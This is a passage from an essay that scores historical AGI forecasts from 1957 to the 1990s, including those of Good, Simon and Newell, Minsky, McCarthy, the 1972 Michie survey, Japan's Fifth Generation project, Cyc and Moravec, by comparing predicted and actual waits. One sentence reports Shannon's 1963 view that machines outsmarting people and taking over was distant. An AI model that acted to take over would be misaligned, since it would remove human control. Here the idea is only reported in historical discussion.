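Some people think AGI came earlier. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser that "we got AGI when we started to have language". In a 2023 essay, he and Peter Norvig had argued that AGI was already here because language models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, thinks a truly intelligent system would learn better than people do from far less reading. Goertzel found that Astra did only what he could do himself, but faster, and that it lacked a creative spark, a standard many people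 would also fail to meet.

Definitions such as the one in *A Definition of AGI* (2025) would make the question more measurable. The paper profiles AI systems against a standard psychological theory that divides human intelligence into broad and narrow abilities. Someone would still have to decide how high a profile must be to count as AGI. Financial markets offer a test that needs no definition of AGI. Economists quoted by Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, expect that real interest rates would reflect it if AI were about to cause explosive growth. But that tests what investors expect AI to do to the economy, and a machine could match human abilities for some years before it transformed economic growth.

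### Scoring with and without an arrival

It makes sense to score every claim twice, once assuming AGI arrived in 2026 and once assuming it has not arrived yet.

| The claim | If AGI arrived in 2026 | If it has not arrived |
|---|---|---|
| AGI in a year before 2026 | Early error, with a known ratio | Early error, with an upper bound on the ratio |
| AGI by a deadline after 2026 | Right | Open |
| AGI in about a given year after 2026 | Late error | Open |
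| No AGI before a given year after 2026, or ever | Wrong | Open |
| No AGI before a given year up to 2026 | Right | Right |

Missed deadlines count as missed whether AGI arrived in 2026 or hasn't arrived yet. The choice between these assumptions mostly affects the verdicts on people who expected a long wait. In 2007, Armstrong guessed that AGI would arrive in 2207, a guess he later abandoned. If AGI arrived in 2026, he predicted a wait of 200 years and the true wait was 19, a ratio of about 10.5. If it hasn't arrived, the guess is still open, and 10.5 is only an upper bound on the ratio, which doesn't show whether he overestimated the wait.

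The dispute over Astra matters a good deal for judging recent forecasters but very little for judging the founders, because the exact year AGI arrived hardly affects the ratio for old predictions. A 1962 prediction that AGI was 16 years away has a ratio of 0.25 if AGI arrived in 2026 and 0.26 if it arrived in 2023. For a 2016 prediction that AGI was ten years away, the same change moves the ratio from a perfect 1 to 1.43.

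### I. J. Good's four estimates

The mathematician I. J. Good published four estimates in eleven years, and judging them requires nearly every rule above. He wrote as a theorist and offered no design for a machine, so he probably doesn't count as an insider.

| Published | Estimate | If AGI arrived in 2026 | If it has not arrived |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1.5 | 20 ÷ 67 = 0.30 | Below 0.30, or void |
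| 1962 | 1978 | 16 ÷ 64 = 0.25 | Below 0.25 |
| 1965 | More probable than not by 2000 | Brier score above 0.25 | Brier score above 0.25 |
| 1970 | About 1994, plus or minus 10 years | 24 ÷ 56 = 0.43 | Below 0.43 |

The first prediction comes from a lecture Good gave at IBM in December 1958, which the company printed the following June as *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959). He guessed that a "really useful" artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which gives a range of about 13 to 30 years, or 1972 to 1989. The guess held only if someone built the brain within 100 years, which he thought was "odds on", or more likely than not.

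Good's statement makes two predictions. The one about the century comes true if AGI arrived in 2026, with a Brier score below 0.25, and otherwise stays open until 2059. The 20-year guess can no longer come true. If the brain arrives by 2059, the guess was too early. If it doesn't, the guess is void, because it applied only if the brain arrived by then. Counting ChatGPT as really useful in 2022 would only raise the ratio to 0.32. Good also thought that no mechanical brain would be really useful until it was nearly capable of designing a better one, so he meant something more powerful than the phrase suggests.

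Muehlhauser quotes a longer scenario from Good, dated 1962. Engineers would first build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then one with that of a baby, then educate it and ask it to design a larger machine. Good guessed that all this would happen in 1978. He put the cost at 10^8.7 dollars, plus or minus 1 in the exponent, or about $50 million to $5 billion. He gave no such margin for the date, so we cannot tell how much a date of 1990 would have surprised him.

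Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) calls it "more probable than not" that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century, but gives no central date to use in a ratio. No one had built one by the end of 2000, so the dispute over 2026 doesn't affect whether the prediction came true. If Good meant 60 per cent, his Brier score is 0.36, and if he meant 90 per cent, it is 0.81. A score of 0.36 would be a modest miss by someone who was properly unsure, but the wording doesn't show which probability he meant.

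By 1970 Good had moved his predicted date to about 1994, plus or minus ten years, in a passage that Muehlhauser quotes. The abstract of the article, *Some future social repercussions of computers* (Good, 1970), gives only "within a few decades", which would have been almost impossible to score. His expected date had become sixteen years later in the eight years since 1962, so he had noticed that progress was slow, but he still did not allow for enough delay.

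Good's margins were also too narrow. His 1959 estimate allowed for a factor of 1.5, but if AGI arrived in 2026, the true wait was 3.35 times his central guess, or about 1.5 cubed. His 1970 estimate would be out by 32 years, about three times its margin. Good never said how often he expected such ranges to contain the truth, so the misses don't prove overconfidence, but they count against him on any ordinary reading of "plus or minus".

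The 1965 and 1970 estimates are for an ultraintelligent machine, which Good defined as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". That is more than AGI requires, so someone could accept Brockman's claim and still say that Good's machine has not arrived, and treat the 0.43 as an upper bound. Good expected the gap between the two to be small. He thought it fairly probable that anyone who could build a machine of ordinary human intelligence could get an ultraintelligent one for double the cost.

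## Scoring the founders of AI, 1957 to 1973

On 14 November 1957 Herbert Simon gave a banquet address, prepared with Allen Newell, at a meeting of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. The printed version, *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958), lists four things they expected to happen within ten years. These are the easiest of the founders' claims to score because each has a deadline and describes a particular step, while most of the other claims from the period are about general intelligence itself.

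Every ratio in the table that depends on AGI uses 2026 as the assumed arrival date. If AGI has not arrived, those ratios are upper bounds.

| Claim | Date implied | Possible fulfilment | Wait ratio or verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell, 1957: a computer is world chess champion | 1967 | Deep Blue, 1997 | 0.25 |
| Simon and Newell, 1957: a computer discovers and proves an important theorem | 1967 | Robbins conjecture, 1996, or Navier–Stokes, 2026 | 0.26 or 0.14 |
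| Simon and Newell, 1957: a computer writes music that critics value | 1967 | No agreed event | Cannot be scored |
| Simon and Newell, 1957: most psychological theories are programs, or describe programs | 1967 | None | 0.14 at most |
| Air Force study group, 1960: machines alone do little military thinking before 1980 | 1980 | None by 1980 | Right, as a denial |
| Minsky, 1961: machines may surpass us "within our lifetime" | 2016, when Minsky died | AGI, 2026 | 0.85 |
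| McCarthy, 1963, as reported later: a fully intelligent machine in a decade | 1973 | AGI, 2026 | 0.16 |
| Shannon, 1963: no spectacular results from simulated nerve cells for a decade or two | 1973 to 1983 | Deep learning, from 2012 | Right |
| Minsky, 1967: AI "substantially solved" within a generation | 1992 to 1997 | AGI, 2026 | 0.42 to 0.51 |
| McCarthy, 1972: perhaps 500 years, perhaps five | 1977 to 2472 | AGI, 2026 | Inside the range |

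### Four predictions for 1967

Chess gives the cleanest result. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in a six-game match in 1997 (Conversable Economist, *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived*, 2020), so the wait was 40 years instead of the predicted ten. That October, Crocker (1997) objected on a mailing list that Deep Blue would probably not have survived the preliminary rounds of the world championship, because IBM had built it specifically to beat Kasparov. Crocker expected to wait another few years. If the true date were 2002, the ratio of predicted to actual wait would fall only from 0.25 to 0.22.

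At least one person thought the forecast absurd from the start. Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* quotes someone who had seen articles about the chess program behind the prediction and recalled laughing "because I knew too much about chess". The recollection misdates the speech to 1956, a year too early, and people remember their good guesses better than their bad ones. Still, knowing how hard chess was may have helped more in judging this forecast than knowing how to program.

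How to score the theorem prediction depends on the word "discover". Colton reviewed the evidence up to 2002 in *Computational Discovery in Pure Mathematics* and concluded that no computer had both discovered and proved a theorem that mathematicians considered important. Computers had done each half separately. A program called Graffiti proposed conjectures about graphs (networks of points and lines) that led to more than 60 papers, but it did not prove them. In 1996 the program EQP proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem that people had failed to solve for more than 60 years, in about eight days of computing. A person had proposed that conjecture.

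If a proof is enough, the date is 1996 and the ratio is 10 ÷ 39 = 0.26. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken settled the four colour theorem with a computer's help in 1976, which would give a ratio of 0.53, but they had designed the proof and the computer checked around 1,500 cases in it. OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations in September 2026 is a much stronger candidate, and it gives 10 ÷ 69 = 0.14. People had posed that question too, which a strict reader could count against it, but hardly anyone would have held a human mathematician to that standard. It would mean that Andrew Wiles did not discover Fermat's Last Theorem.

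There is no sensible way to score the music prediction, because critics have no formal way to reach a collective verdict. Simon told his audience that the ILLIAC computer at the University of Illinois was already composing music, using what he believed was Palestrina's counterpoint, and that a competent judge found the results aesthetically interesting. On a generous reading, the prediction had nearly come true before he made it, but a strict reading requires a consensus that critics often fail to reach about human composers.

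The fourth prediction was that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about the characteristics of programs. Conversable Economist leaves out the words after "qualitative statements", and without them almost any theory would qualify. Psychologists did take up computer models, and Newell spent much of his career on them. But it would be hard to argue that most theories in psychology have ever taken this form, so after 69 years the ratio can be at most 0.14.

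When the computer scientist William Rapaport asked Simon in 1998 for a citation for his chess prediction, Simon replied that the predictions were "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and that in the equivalent position he would make them again, for the same reasons (Rapaport and Simon, 1998). He had a point about the direction of progress. Few people in 1957 would have listed chess and theorem-proving among the things machines would soon do, and machines have now done both. But all four predictions include the words "within ten years", and the two that came true took about four to seven times as long.

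He also told Colton that progress on theorems had been slow because researchers had largely dropped heuristics, the rules of thumb that he and Newell relied on, in favour of methods that are certain to find a proof eventually. Those methods struggle with hard results because the number of possibilities grows too quickly. This may well be true, but predicting what a field will achieve also means predicting what its members will choose to work on.

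### What the founders had seen working

Simon warned his audience that examples of successful programs were "still very few", then listed most of them. Oliver Selfridge and G. P. Dinneen had written a program that learned to tell a picture of the letter O from one of the letter A. One computer designed small electric motors from customers' specifications, another played "a pretty fair game of checkers", and several could play rudimentary chess.

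Herbert Simon, Allen Newell and J. C. Shaw wrote the Logic Theorist, a program that searched for proofs in formal logic. They gave it 52 theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell's attempt to derive mathematics from logic, and it proved 38 of them. One of its proofs was more elegant than the one in the book. Russell wrote to Simon that he was delighted, but the Journal of Symbolic Logic refused a paper on the proof because it listed the program as an author.

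Why did this look close to general intelligence? The argument in the talk depends on a distinction between two kinds of problem. A well-structured problem can be stated in numbers and solved by a known, practical method. Most of what executives decide is ill-structured, and Simon gave three ways in which a problem can be so:

- The important variables may be words or symbols. Someone who drafts a sick-leave policy is searching for words.
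- The goal may be vague. It's unclear, for instance, what would count as a good school system.
- There may be no practical procedure for finding the answer.

People solve such problems anyway, and Simon and Newell thought people did it by heuristic search, the method the Logic Theorist used. If Simon and Newell were right, the hard part was over, and what remained was to extend the method to new subjects.

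Proofs in logic are ill-structured in the first and third ways, because they involve symbols and the Logic Theorist had no efficient procedure for finding them. But the goal is exact. The program was given the formula to reach and the steps the rules allowed, and it could check whether it had finished. A person drafting a sick-leave policy has none of this information, so the program's success was not evidence about the problems that Simon said mattered most to executives.

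An old assumption made the mistake easier to make. In *Allen Newell*, a chapter of *This Could Be Important*, Pamela McCorduck writes that the Logic Theorist and its successor, the General Problem Solver, seemed to confirm a belief at least as old as Aristotle, that reasoning was the glory of human intelligence. If machines could already reason, it was natural to expect less impressive abilities to follow. The researchers realised that they didn't know how people think, but according to a history that Muehlhauser quotes, most of them at first saw this as a minor problem that they would overcome within a few years.

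Some readers objected to the talk at once. Richard Bellman, a mathematician known for his work on optimisation, called it irresponsible to say that machines "think", "learn" and "create" without defining the words. In a reply quoted by Gigerenzer and Goldstein, Simon and Newell said they meant exactly what the words mean when applied to human behaviour. That rules out the kindest interpretation of the speech, that they were using everyday words in a modest technical sense.

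Newell came to know the limits of these programs well. The National Academy of Sciences' biographical memoir *Allen Newell* (2024) describes how, after the first burst of programs, he turned increasingly to the inflexibilities that kept them from growing into a general theory of the mind. He published his last book on the subject in 1990. The AI group at MIT had reached a similar diagnosis by the end of the 1960s. The famous programs had each used very few kinds of knowledge, and in its *Proposal to ARPA for Research on Artificial Intelligence at M.I.T., 1970–1971*, the group told its military funder that the most important problems centred on using many different kinds in the same system.

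### Minsky's lifetime and Minsky's generation

In 1961 Marvin Minsky, then 33, said that "within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence", and added that he believed Simon and his colleagues agreed. Minsky lived until 2016. If his death was the deadline, he allowed 55 years for something that took 65, a ratio of 0.85, which is the best of any optimistic claim in the table. The ratio is that high partly because he lived so long. If he had expected to live to 75, the deadline would have been 2003 and the ratio 42 ÷ 65 = 0.65. Surpassing us is also a higher bar than AGI, which would lower the ratio further, and by saying "may" he committed himself to very little.

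Minsky was much bolder in 1967 than he had been six years earlier. In a book that Muehlhauser quotes, he set a closer deadline and dropped the "may". He was "convinced" that within a generation few compartments of intellect would remain outside the machine's realm, and that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". If a generation is 25 to 30 years, the deadline fell between 1992 and 1997. If AGI arrived in 2026, the actual wait was about twice as long as he predicted. "Few compartments" is arguably a lower standard than AGI, but even if ChatGPT met it in 2022, the predicted wait was still only 0.45 to 0.55 times the actual one.

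Minsky also badly underestimated how much computing power would be needed. At a panel discussion in 1961, he said it was possible, though he doubted it, that the IBM 704, a computer of the 1950s, could be as intelligent as a person "in fairly broad areas" if it had more memory. Muehlhauser points out that a Samsung phone of the 2010s is about 2.9 million times faster than a 704. At the panel, Minsky also offered to bet, without giving a date, that the 704, properly programmed, could read printed letters faster than a human. John Pierce, who ran research at Bell Labs and said he was no expert on computers, liked the bet but asked how long he would have to wait for the result, adding, "Will I live so long?"

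### What changed McCarthy's estimate

John McCarthy seems to have greatly changed his mind about how long AI would take. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that when McCarthy set up the AI project at Stanford in 1963, his goal was to have a fully intelligent machine within ten years. Moravec considered this plausible for the time. In 1977 McCarthy told a journalist that such a machine would take five to 500 years.

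The earlier figure is the less reliable of the two. Moravec recorded it 25 years later, and he called it a goal, which is not quite a forecast. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of John McCarthy* (2007), McCarthy gave a more practical account of how the laboratory began. He wanted robots that could pick things up, which required computers that could describe what they saw, and he applied for a large military grant to work on this. He did not mention a ten-year goal. Few records may exist to settle the matter, since an official at the funding agency once remarked that McCarthy had never submitted a quarterly progress report. The goal therefore belongs in the table with a warning that its ratio of 0.16 should not carry much weight.

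It does fit his other beliefs at the time. In the oral history he called his hopes for the Dartmouth summer of 1956 "very much over optimistic".

McCarthy had used the later figure before the 1977 quotation, which was the earliest source Muehlhauser could find. On 21 April 1972 he wrote from Stanford University to Donald Michie, who led AI research at Edinburgh, that the time needed "may be five hundred years, but it may be only five years". He said that some fundamental discoveries had yet to be made, that most likely nobody had even identified the fundamental problems, and that it might take a stroke of genius like Newton's or Einstein's. The letter makes Minsky's denial of the *Life* quotation a little more believable, because Minsky later said that he had shared this view of McCarthy's in 1970.

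So the change came sometime in the nine years before April 1972. The Lighthill report was published and DARPA cut its spending after that, so neither can have caused it. McCarthy's own explanation is that AI turned out to be harder than he had thought. From 1958 on, he had planned to write down common-sense knowledge in formal logic so that a program could reason with it. Cordell Green had tried to carry out this plan by 1969, but in 2007 McCarthy still described representing common sense as unsolved, or at best partly solved.

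McCarthy had also come to think that the necessary ideas were missing, and, as he told the Computer History Museum, "you don't know when somebody's going to come up with it". Someone who thinks the ideas are in place and only the work remains can estimate a date, as an engineer does for a bridge.

McCarthy seems to have believed that the date was very uncertain, though saying so also gave him a convenient reason to put off a discussion. He wrote the letter to say what line he would take at a conference on the social effects of machine intelligence, at Villa Serbelloni on Lake Como, and he doubted that the meeting would be useful. Powell (2023), in *The 'artificial intelligentsia' and its discontents*, argues that the participants' claims that it was too early to speculate were disingenuous, and that threats to their funding were part of the motive. But McCarthy went on saying the same thing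 long after the conference, when he no longer had that discussion to put off. In slides that mention Ray Kurzweil's forecasts, he answered the question of when human-level AI would come with "Maybe 5 years. Maybe 500 years."

McCarthy's range of five to 500 years is so wide that it can hardly fail. If AGI arrived in 2026, the ordinary midpoint, about 252 years, would be a large late error, with a ratio of 4.7. The geometric mean, which suits ratios better, is √(5 × 500) = 50 years. Counted from 1972, that gives 2022 and a ratio of 0.93 on the same assumption. This is closer than any date his colleagues offered, but McCarthy, who came to say that he didn't know, never gave 50 years as his best guess and should not get credit for it.

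### The cautious insiders

In 1961 Claude Shannon, who had signed the Dartmouth proposal, described a chart on which his friend Ed Moore had arranged computer scientists by how far they believed computers could think. Those on the far right saw a computer as a glorified slide rule, and those on the far left thought machines were already close to thinking. Moore had put Shannon "a little left of center".

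Even so, Shannon thought the machines of his day worked very differently from brains. A brain could lose many parts and keep working, but one wrong connection would generally make a computer malfunction. Computers also did one small operation at a time, while brains did a great many at once. He suspected that a machine good at recognising patterns would spread each function over many components, so that nobody could say what a particular transistor was for. This is a fair description of the neural networks that came to dominate AI half a century later. Shannon thought such a machine might be very difficult for humans to invent.

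Shannon made some rough forecasts in 1963, which Muehlhauser reproduces. He expected nothing spectacular within "the next decade or two" from attempts to simulate the brain's nerve cells, unless there was a breakthrough in neurophysiology. That was right, since deep learning took off only around 2012. He thought first-rate translation would need programs with some primitive notion of meaning and might take some time. He also thought the problem of machines getting smarter than people and starting to take over was a long way off and might never arise. He was more hopeful about heuristic programming, where he expected remarkable advances in ten or twenty years. This was his weakest forecast, since the main commercial success by 1983 was expert systems, which were useful but narrow.

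It is easy to score well by saying AGI won't come soon, and Shannon gave few dates that could have been proved wrong, so his reasons deserve more credit than his score. He was largely right about what the existing machines lacked, at a time when Minsky thought an IBM 704 with more memory might be enough.

The Air Force study group that J. C. R. Licklider cited in 1960 was also right if it meant only that machines would not do much military thinking by themselves before 1980. If it meant that they would start in about 1980, its estimate was probably too early, though nobody has established when they did start.

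Licklider doubted that thinking machines were close, but he evidently still considered ambitious AI research worth supporting. He moved to ARPA, later called DARPA, and gave McCarthy a moderate grant when McCarthy arrived at Stanford in 1962 and asked for money to work on AI. The size of the period's budgets is therefore weak evidence of when the people who approved them expected results.

### Sixty-seven computer scientists in 1972

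Michie prepared a questionnaire for the Serbelloni conference, and the ten members of its working party were to fill it in on the first day and again on the last. The same questions then went to 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in the field or close to it, according to Powell. One question asked how many years it would take to build computers with the intelligence of an adult human. The answers can be scored as bands:

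| Expected wait | Share | Implied date | If AGI arrived in 2026 | If it has not arrived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years or less | 27% | By 1992 | Early, ratio 0.37 at most | Early |
| 20 to 50 years | 32% | 1992 to 2022 | Early, ratio 0.37 to 0.93 | Early |
| More than 50 years | 42% | After 2022 | Right | Right that it would not come by 2022 |

The shares add up to 101% because of rounding. The last band is lenient, since predictions of a 55-year wait and a 1,000-year wait count as equally right.

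Katja Grace of AI Impacts observed in *Michie and overoptimism* (2015) that almost three quarters of the respondents had not yet been proved wrong. By the end of 2022, the middle group's deadline had also passed, leaving 42% not yet proved wrong. The scoring is sensitive to the 2022 cutoff, because anyone who believes that AGI arrived with ChatGPT that year has to mark the middle group right and the last group wrong.

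The published figures also differ. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) lists the answers as 0% for five years, 1% for ten, 17% for 20, 19% for 50 and 25% for more than 50. These add up to only 62%, most likely because someone mistook numbers of people for percentages. If 60 people answered the question, 19 of them make up 32% and 25 make up 42%, as in the other version. The remaining 16 would make up 27%, though Müller and Bostrom's figures for those answers add up to 18, perhaps because they took the numbers from a graph. A reader who trusted their table would think that only 18% of the respondents expected human-level machines within 20 years.

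The median survey respondent expected a wait of between 20 and 50 years. Minsky's 1967 forecast of a "generation" had a deadline close to the latest date expected by the most optimistic 27% of respondents. Simon's 1960 forecast of twenty years and the disputed forecast in *Life* had even earlier deadlines. The famous quotations therefore came from roughly the most optimistic quarter of opinion, at least as it stood in 1972.

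Opinion may have been different ten years earlier. By 1972 the respondents had watched fifteen years of slow progress, and McCarthy was surely not the only one to have changed his mind. Some respondents worked only in neighboring fields and had made no promises about AI. Nobody asked them how sure they were, so the survey can't show whether they were overconfident. Michie's account of the method is very brief, and AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* notes that it is unclear whether he ran the poll himself.

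The survey still compares well with a much later one. In 2006 the organisers of a fiftieth-anniversary conference at Dartmouth asked the audience when machines would first be able to simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence. According to results obtained by Müller and Bostrom, 41% of the 123 respondents answered more than 50 years, another 41% answered never, and only 7% chose 25 years or less. The wording was stricter than Michie's, and the audience included graduate students and a few theoreticians as well as prominent researchers. But if AGI arrived in 2026, 20 years after the conference, at least four in five respondents had put it more than 30 years too late.

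## Scoring the large programmes and hardware forecasts of the 1980s and 1990s

The usual history of AI has two booms with a winter between them. *Broken Promises & Empty Threats* (Garvey, 2018) places the booms around 1960 and in the 1980s, and adds that AI insiders wrote most of this history. The dated forecasts mostly don't support the conclusion that the field twice promised human-level machines and failed to deliver them.

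The main dataset contains only three individual forecasts of human-level machine intelligence published between 1971 and 1992, according to Muehlhauser. Hans Moravec made two of them and the AI scientist David Waltz made the third. All three extrapolated trends in computing power and had little to do with the boom in expert systems. The dataset omits some forecasts, but a wave of AGI promises like that of the 1960s would surely have added more than three.

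Press coverage from the time was also more cautious than its headlines. In 1982 Fortune asked whether researchers were on the threshold of a breakthrough to genuine intelligence, but most of the article described how hard it was to make even simple programs work. Patrick Winston of MIT told the magazine he worried about "romantic expectations that, unfulfilled, will lead to great disappointment". Two years later the same writer reported that Minsky and Roger Schank thought expert systems relied largely on 20-year-old techniques that cheaper computers had made practical.

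Drew McDermott, who moderated the 1984 "AI winter" panel, described deep unease among researchers with more than about four years in the field, who feared that expectations were too high and would end in disaster. McDermott gave no date, so there is no ratio to calculate, but the market for specialised AI computers collapsed three years later.

### Japan's Fifth Generation plan

Japan's Fifth Generation project is the best evidence for a second round of AGI promises. The trade ministry announced it in 1981 and set up an institute, ICOT, to run it from 1982. ICOT based its work on logic programming, in which the programmer states facts and rules and the computer draws conclusions from them. Tohru Moto-oka of Tokyo University, who chaired the project's main committee, wrote that in the new systems "intelligence will be greatly improved to match that of a human being". This is close to a promise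 of AGI, although he was explaining how computers would become easier to use and proposed no test of the claim.

The rest of the plan was much more specific. Gaines's *Perspectives on Fifth Generation Computing* (1984) reviewed the plan's 27 or so projects, most of which had numerical targets. The table combines some of these targets with the formal goals for the prototype, which Kahaner's *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary* (1993) took from a Japanese account. Speeds are in logical inferences per second (LIPS), where one inference is a single step of deduction.

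| Target | Result |
|---|---|
| A prototype with 1,000 processors | Roughly met, counting several machines together |
| A speed of 100 million to 1 billion LIPS | Met at the bottom of the range |
| Ten million transistors on a chip by 1990 | Missed for processors; Intel's Pentium of 1993 had about three million |
| Translation with a 100,000-word vocabulary and 90% accuracy, at no more than 30% of the human cost | Missed |
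| A typewriter that takes dictation, with a 10,000-word vocabulary | Missed; commercial software did this in English in 1997, a ratio of 0.67 |
| A Go program at amateur grade 1 | Missed; programs reached this level around 2010, a ratio of 0.36 |

The ratios assume a ten-year deadline from 1982. The translation target has none because its later fulfilment depends on what the 90% measures.

ICOT did well on hardware. Its first machine, finished in December 1983, ran at about 30,000 logical inferences per second (LIPS). By 1992 its parallel machines reached about 100 million LIPS, more than 3,000 times as fast. Tärnlund, in *FGCS Project Evaluation Report*, judged that the project had "more than reached" its bold performance target. That judgment is generous, since 100 million was the lowest speed that would count as success, and Tärnlund conceded that the unit might have changed slightly during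 the project. *Overview of The Fifth Generation Computer Systems Project*, by ICOT, also gives a count of about 1,000 processors, but this is a figure "in total" that apparently covers more than one machine.

The intelligent applications fared much worse. In October 1989 ICOT showed its computer to American scientists at the Argonne National Laboratory, and the Los Angeles Times' *‘Fifth-Generation Computer’ Makes U.S. Debut* (1989) reported that it didn't talk. The project's leaders acknowledged that they had not made the advances in AI they originally expected. Kazuhiro Fuchi, who ran the project, said that its main goal was now parallel processing and that progress on it was very satisfactory. In 1992 ICOT had a legal reasoning system and a program that wrote other programs, but it listed natural language processing among the fields it hoped to enter.

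Whether the project succeeded depends on which goals count. Tärnlund said he was judging it by its plan for parallel inference and not by the wider vision. Tick (1992), in *ICOT Evaluation Report*, found that most foreign researchers praised that vision and saw the lack of commercially competitive hardware as the main failure. Tick had worked at ICOT on a visitor's grant, and many of the foreigners who knew the project well were logic programmers who had reason to like it. One of them, Shapiro (1992), went back to a report he had written ten years earlier, which described the ultimate goal as complete systems for "the major computer applications of the next decade". The project failed by that standard. The record should include the results for both the parallel inference plan and the ultimate goal, because forecasters shouldn't be able to replace a missed target with one they have hit.

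Gaines underestimated how difficult the targets were. He called those for translation "not too demanding" and those for speech and question answering "not very demanding at the current state of the art". He had evidence for this view, since an American military programme set out in 1971 to recognise connected speech from a 1,000-word vocabulary with less than 10% error, and had comfortably succeeded by 1976. But its systems worked only in a restricted subject area, and moving from there to general use took much longer than a tenfold increase in vocabulary might suggest.

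### What the Japanese promised and what Americans heard

Some of the most ambitious promises about the Japanese project came from outside Japan. In 1983 Edward Feigenbaum, a pioneer of expert systems, and Pamela McCorduck published a book that presented the project as a challenge to the United States. Feigenbaum suggested that it might lead to systems that improved fishing catches or energy management. Fuchi told Ahl (1984), in *Progress on the project*, that expecting such results from the first ten years would be unrealistic. He also said he had long had "a very skeptical opinion of AI", though he didn't think it was impossible. The interview appeared in Creative Computing (1984). In another article in the same issue, American readers read about computers that would learn, make decisions and do other things once thought to be "the exclusive province of human reason".

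Journalists also inflated the project's scale. The Los Angeles Times called it a multibillion-dollar effort comparable to the moon landing. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) gives the cost as 54.15 billion yen, or about $417 million. The project began with about 40 researchers on loan, mostly from computer companies.

American researchers had something to gain from alarm about Japan's Fifth Generation project. In *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck* (1983), John McCarthy observed that Western computer scientists were using the project to spur on their colleagues and governments. They succeeded in the United States, where companies formed a research consortium in Texas called MCC and the Defense Department began a large programme whose aims included self-steering tanks, according to a 1992 New York Times story that Watkins reproduces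 in *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*. Feigenbaum and McCorduck had made two predictions that can be checked: that knowledge engineering, the craft of building expert systems, would dominate computing by the 1990s, and that America would fall behind without a coherent effort of its own. The first was wrong. The second is harder to score because America did respond, though Japan never took the lead they feared.

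Foreign exaggeration explains only part of the failure. The Japanese themselves set the targets for translation, speech and Go, and the sentence about human intelligence was Moto-oka's. Fuchi acknowledged in 1992 that people were criticising the project "because we have failed to achieve such grand goals".

McCarthy's review contains one of the best forecasts of the decade, and it was right about both halves of ICOT's project. He called parallel machines for logic programming a straightforward engineering task and had little doubt that ICOT would succeed in building them. He wasn't optimistic that it would achieve common-sense knowledge and reasoning on time, because these needed fundamental discoveries "that cannot be scheduled in advance". When he had asked on a visit who was working on common sense, the answer was "no-one". The review came eleven years after he had written to Michie that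 the fundamental problems of AI probably remained unidentified.

### Cyc

Douglas Lenat began Cyc at MCC in 1984 to give computers common sense. He thought expert systems broke down so easily because they lacked the everyday knowledge that encyclopedia writers assume their readers have. For example, a person can't be in two places at once, and people who die stay dead. His staff would type in such facts as logical statements. Lenat expected that once Cyc knew enough, it would understand ordinary text and learn mostly by reading, with people there to answer its questions, and that it would later make discoveries of its own.

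Lenat planned on about ten years of work. In the mid-1990s, Cyc was supposed to start learning by reading instead of relying on people to type knowledge in, but that didn't happen. The project left MCC at the end of 1994 and continued as a company, Cycorp, which found some commercial and government uses for the system but kept adding knowledge largely by hand. Lenat also greatly underestimated the work. In 1986 he expected to need about 250,000 rules, but by the late 2010s Cyc had more than 20 million and still wasn't finished.

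If only Cyc itself can fulfil the prediction, the ratio of the predicted wait (ten years) to the actual wait (42 years so far) is at most 0.24. If any machine that picks up common knowledge by reading counts, the wait ended by 2022 with ChatGPT, and the ratio is 0.26. The second reading also shows that Lenat was right that a machine could learn most of what it needed from text, but wrong that people would first have to write down the basics in logic.

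Much the same happened to the Fifth Generation's list. Machines now translate, take dictation and play Go far better than the plan required, and they do it with neural networks. Gaines had noticed this pattern in a 1974 forecast by an analyst named Withington. Withington correctly guessed that the next generation of computers would help people make decisions, but he expected them to use magnetic bubble memory, which soon lost out to semiconductors.

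### Moravec's arithmetic

Moravec, Waltz, Vinge and Kurzweil set no such programme of work. They relied on hardware extrapolation, which means estimating the computing power of the brain and projecting when computers will match it. Moravec gave the calculation in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. It has four steps:

1. The retina does processing that engineers had tried to copy in robot vision, and Moravec estimated that a computer would need about 10⁹ calculations per second to match it.
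2. He took the whole brain to be worth about 10,000 retinas, which gives 10⁹ × 10⁴ = 10¹³ calculations per second.
3. The best supercomputers of the time managed about 10¹⁰, so they were too slow by a factor of 1,000.
4. The computing power that a dollar could buy had been growing about a thousandfold every 20 years, so the gap would close in about 2008.

Moravec accordingly wrote that, if the trend continued, a $10 million supercomputer with the power of a human brain would be available before 2010. The "2010" attached to his name comes from this forecast, which was only about hardware. He expected the same power in a $1,000 personal computer by 2030. He separately predicted that robots with human intelligence would be common within fifty years, or by 2038.

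The hardware Moravec forecast for 2010 arrived years early. In 2003 Virginia Tech built a supercomputer from 1,100 Apple desktop computers for about $5 million, and it ran at just over 10¹³ operations per second. Nobody thought it was as intelligent as a person. Reading 2010 as Moravec's date for AGI ignores the date he gave for intelligent robots, though it has some basis because he thought AI programs improved about as fast as researchers got better computers. On that reading, his forecast counts as an early error, with a ratio of 22 ÷ 38 = 0.58 if AGI arrived in 2026.

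In a 1998 article, *When Will Computer Hardware Match the Human Brain?*, Moravec raised his estimate of the brain's computing power to about 10¹⁴ instructions per second and predicted that cheap machines would reach this in the 2020s. The prediction was close, since a $1,599 video game graphics card could do about 0.8 × 10¹⁴ arithmetic operations per second in 2022.

### Vinge and Kurzweil

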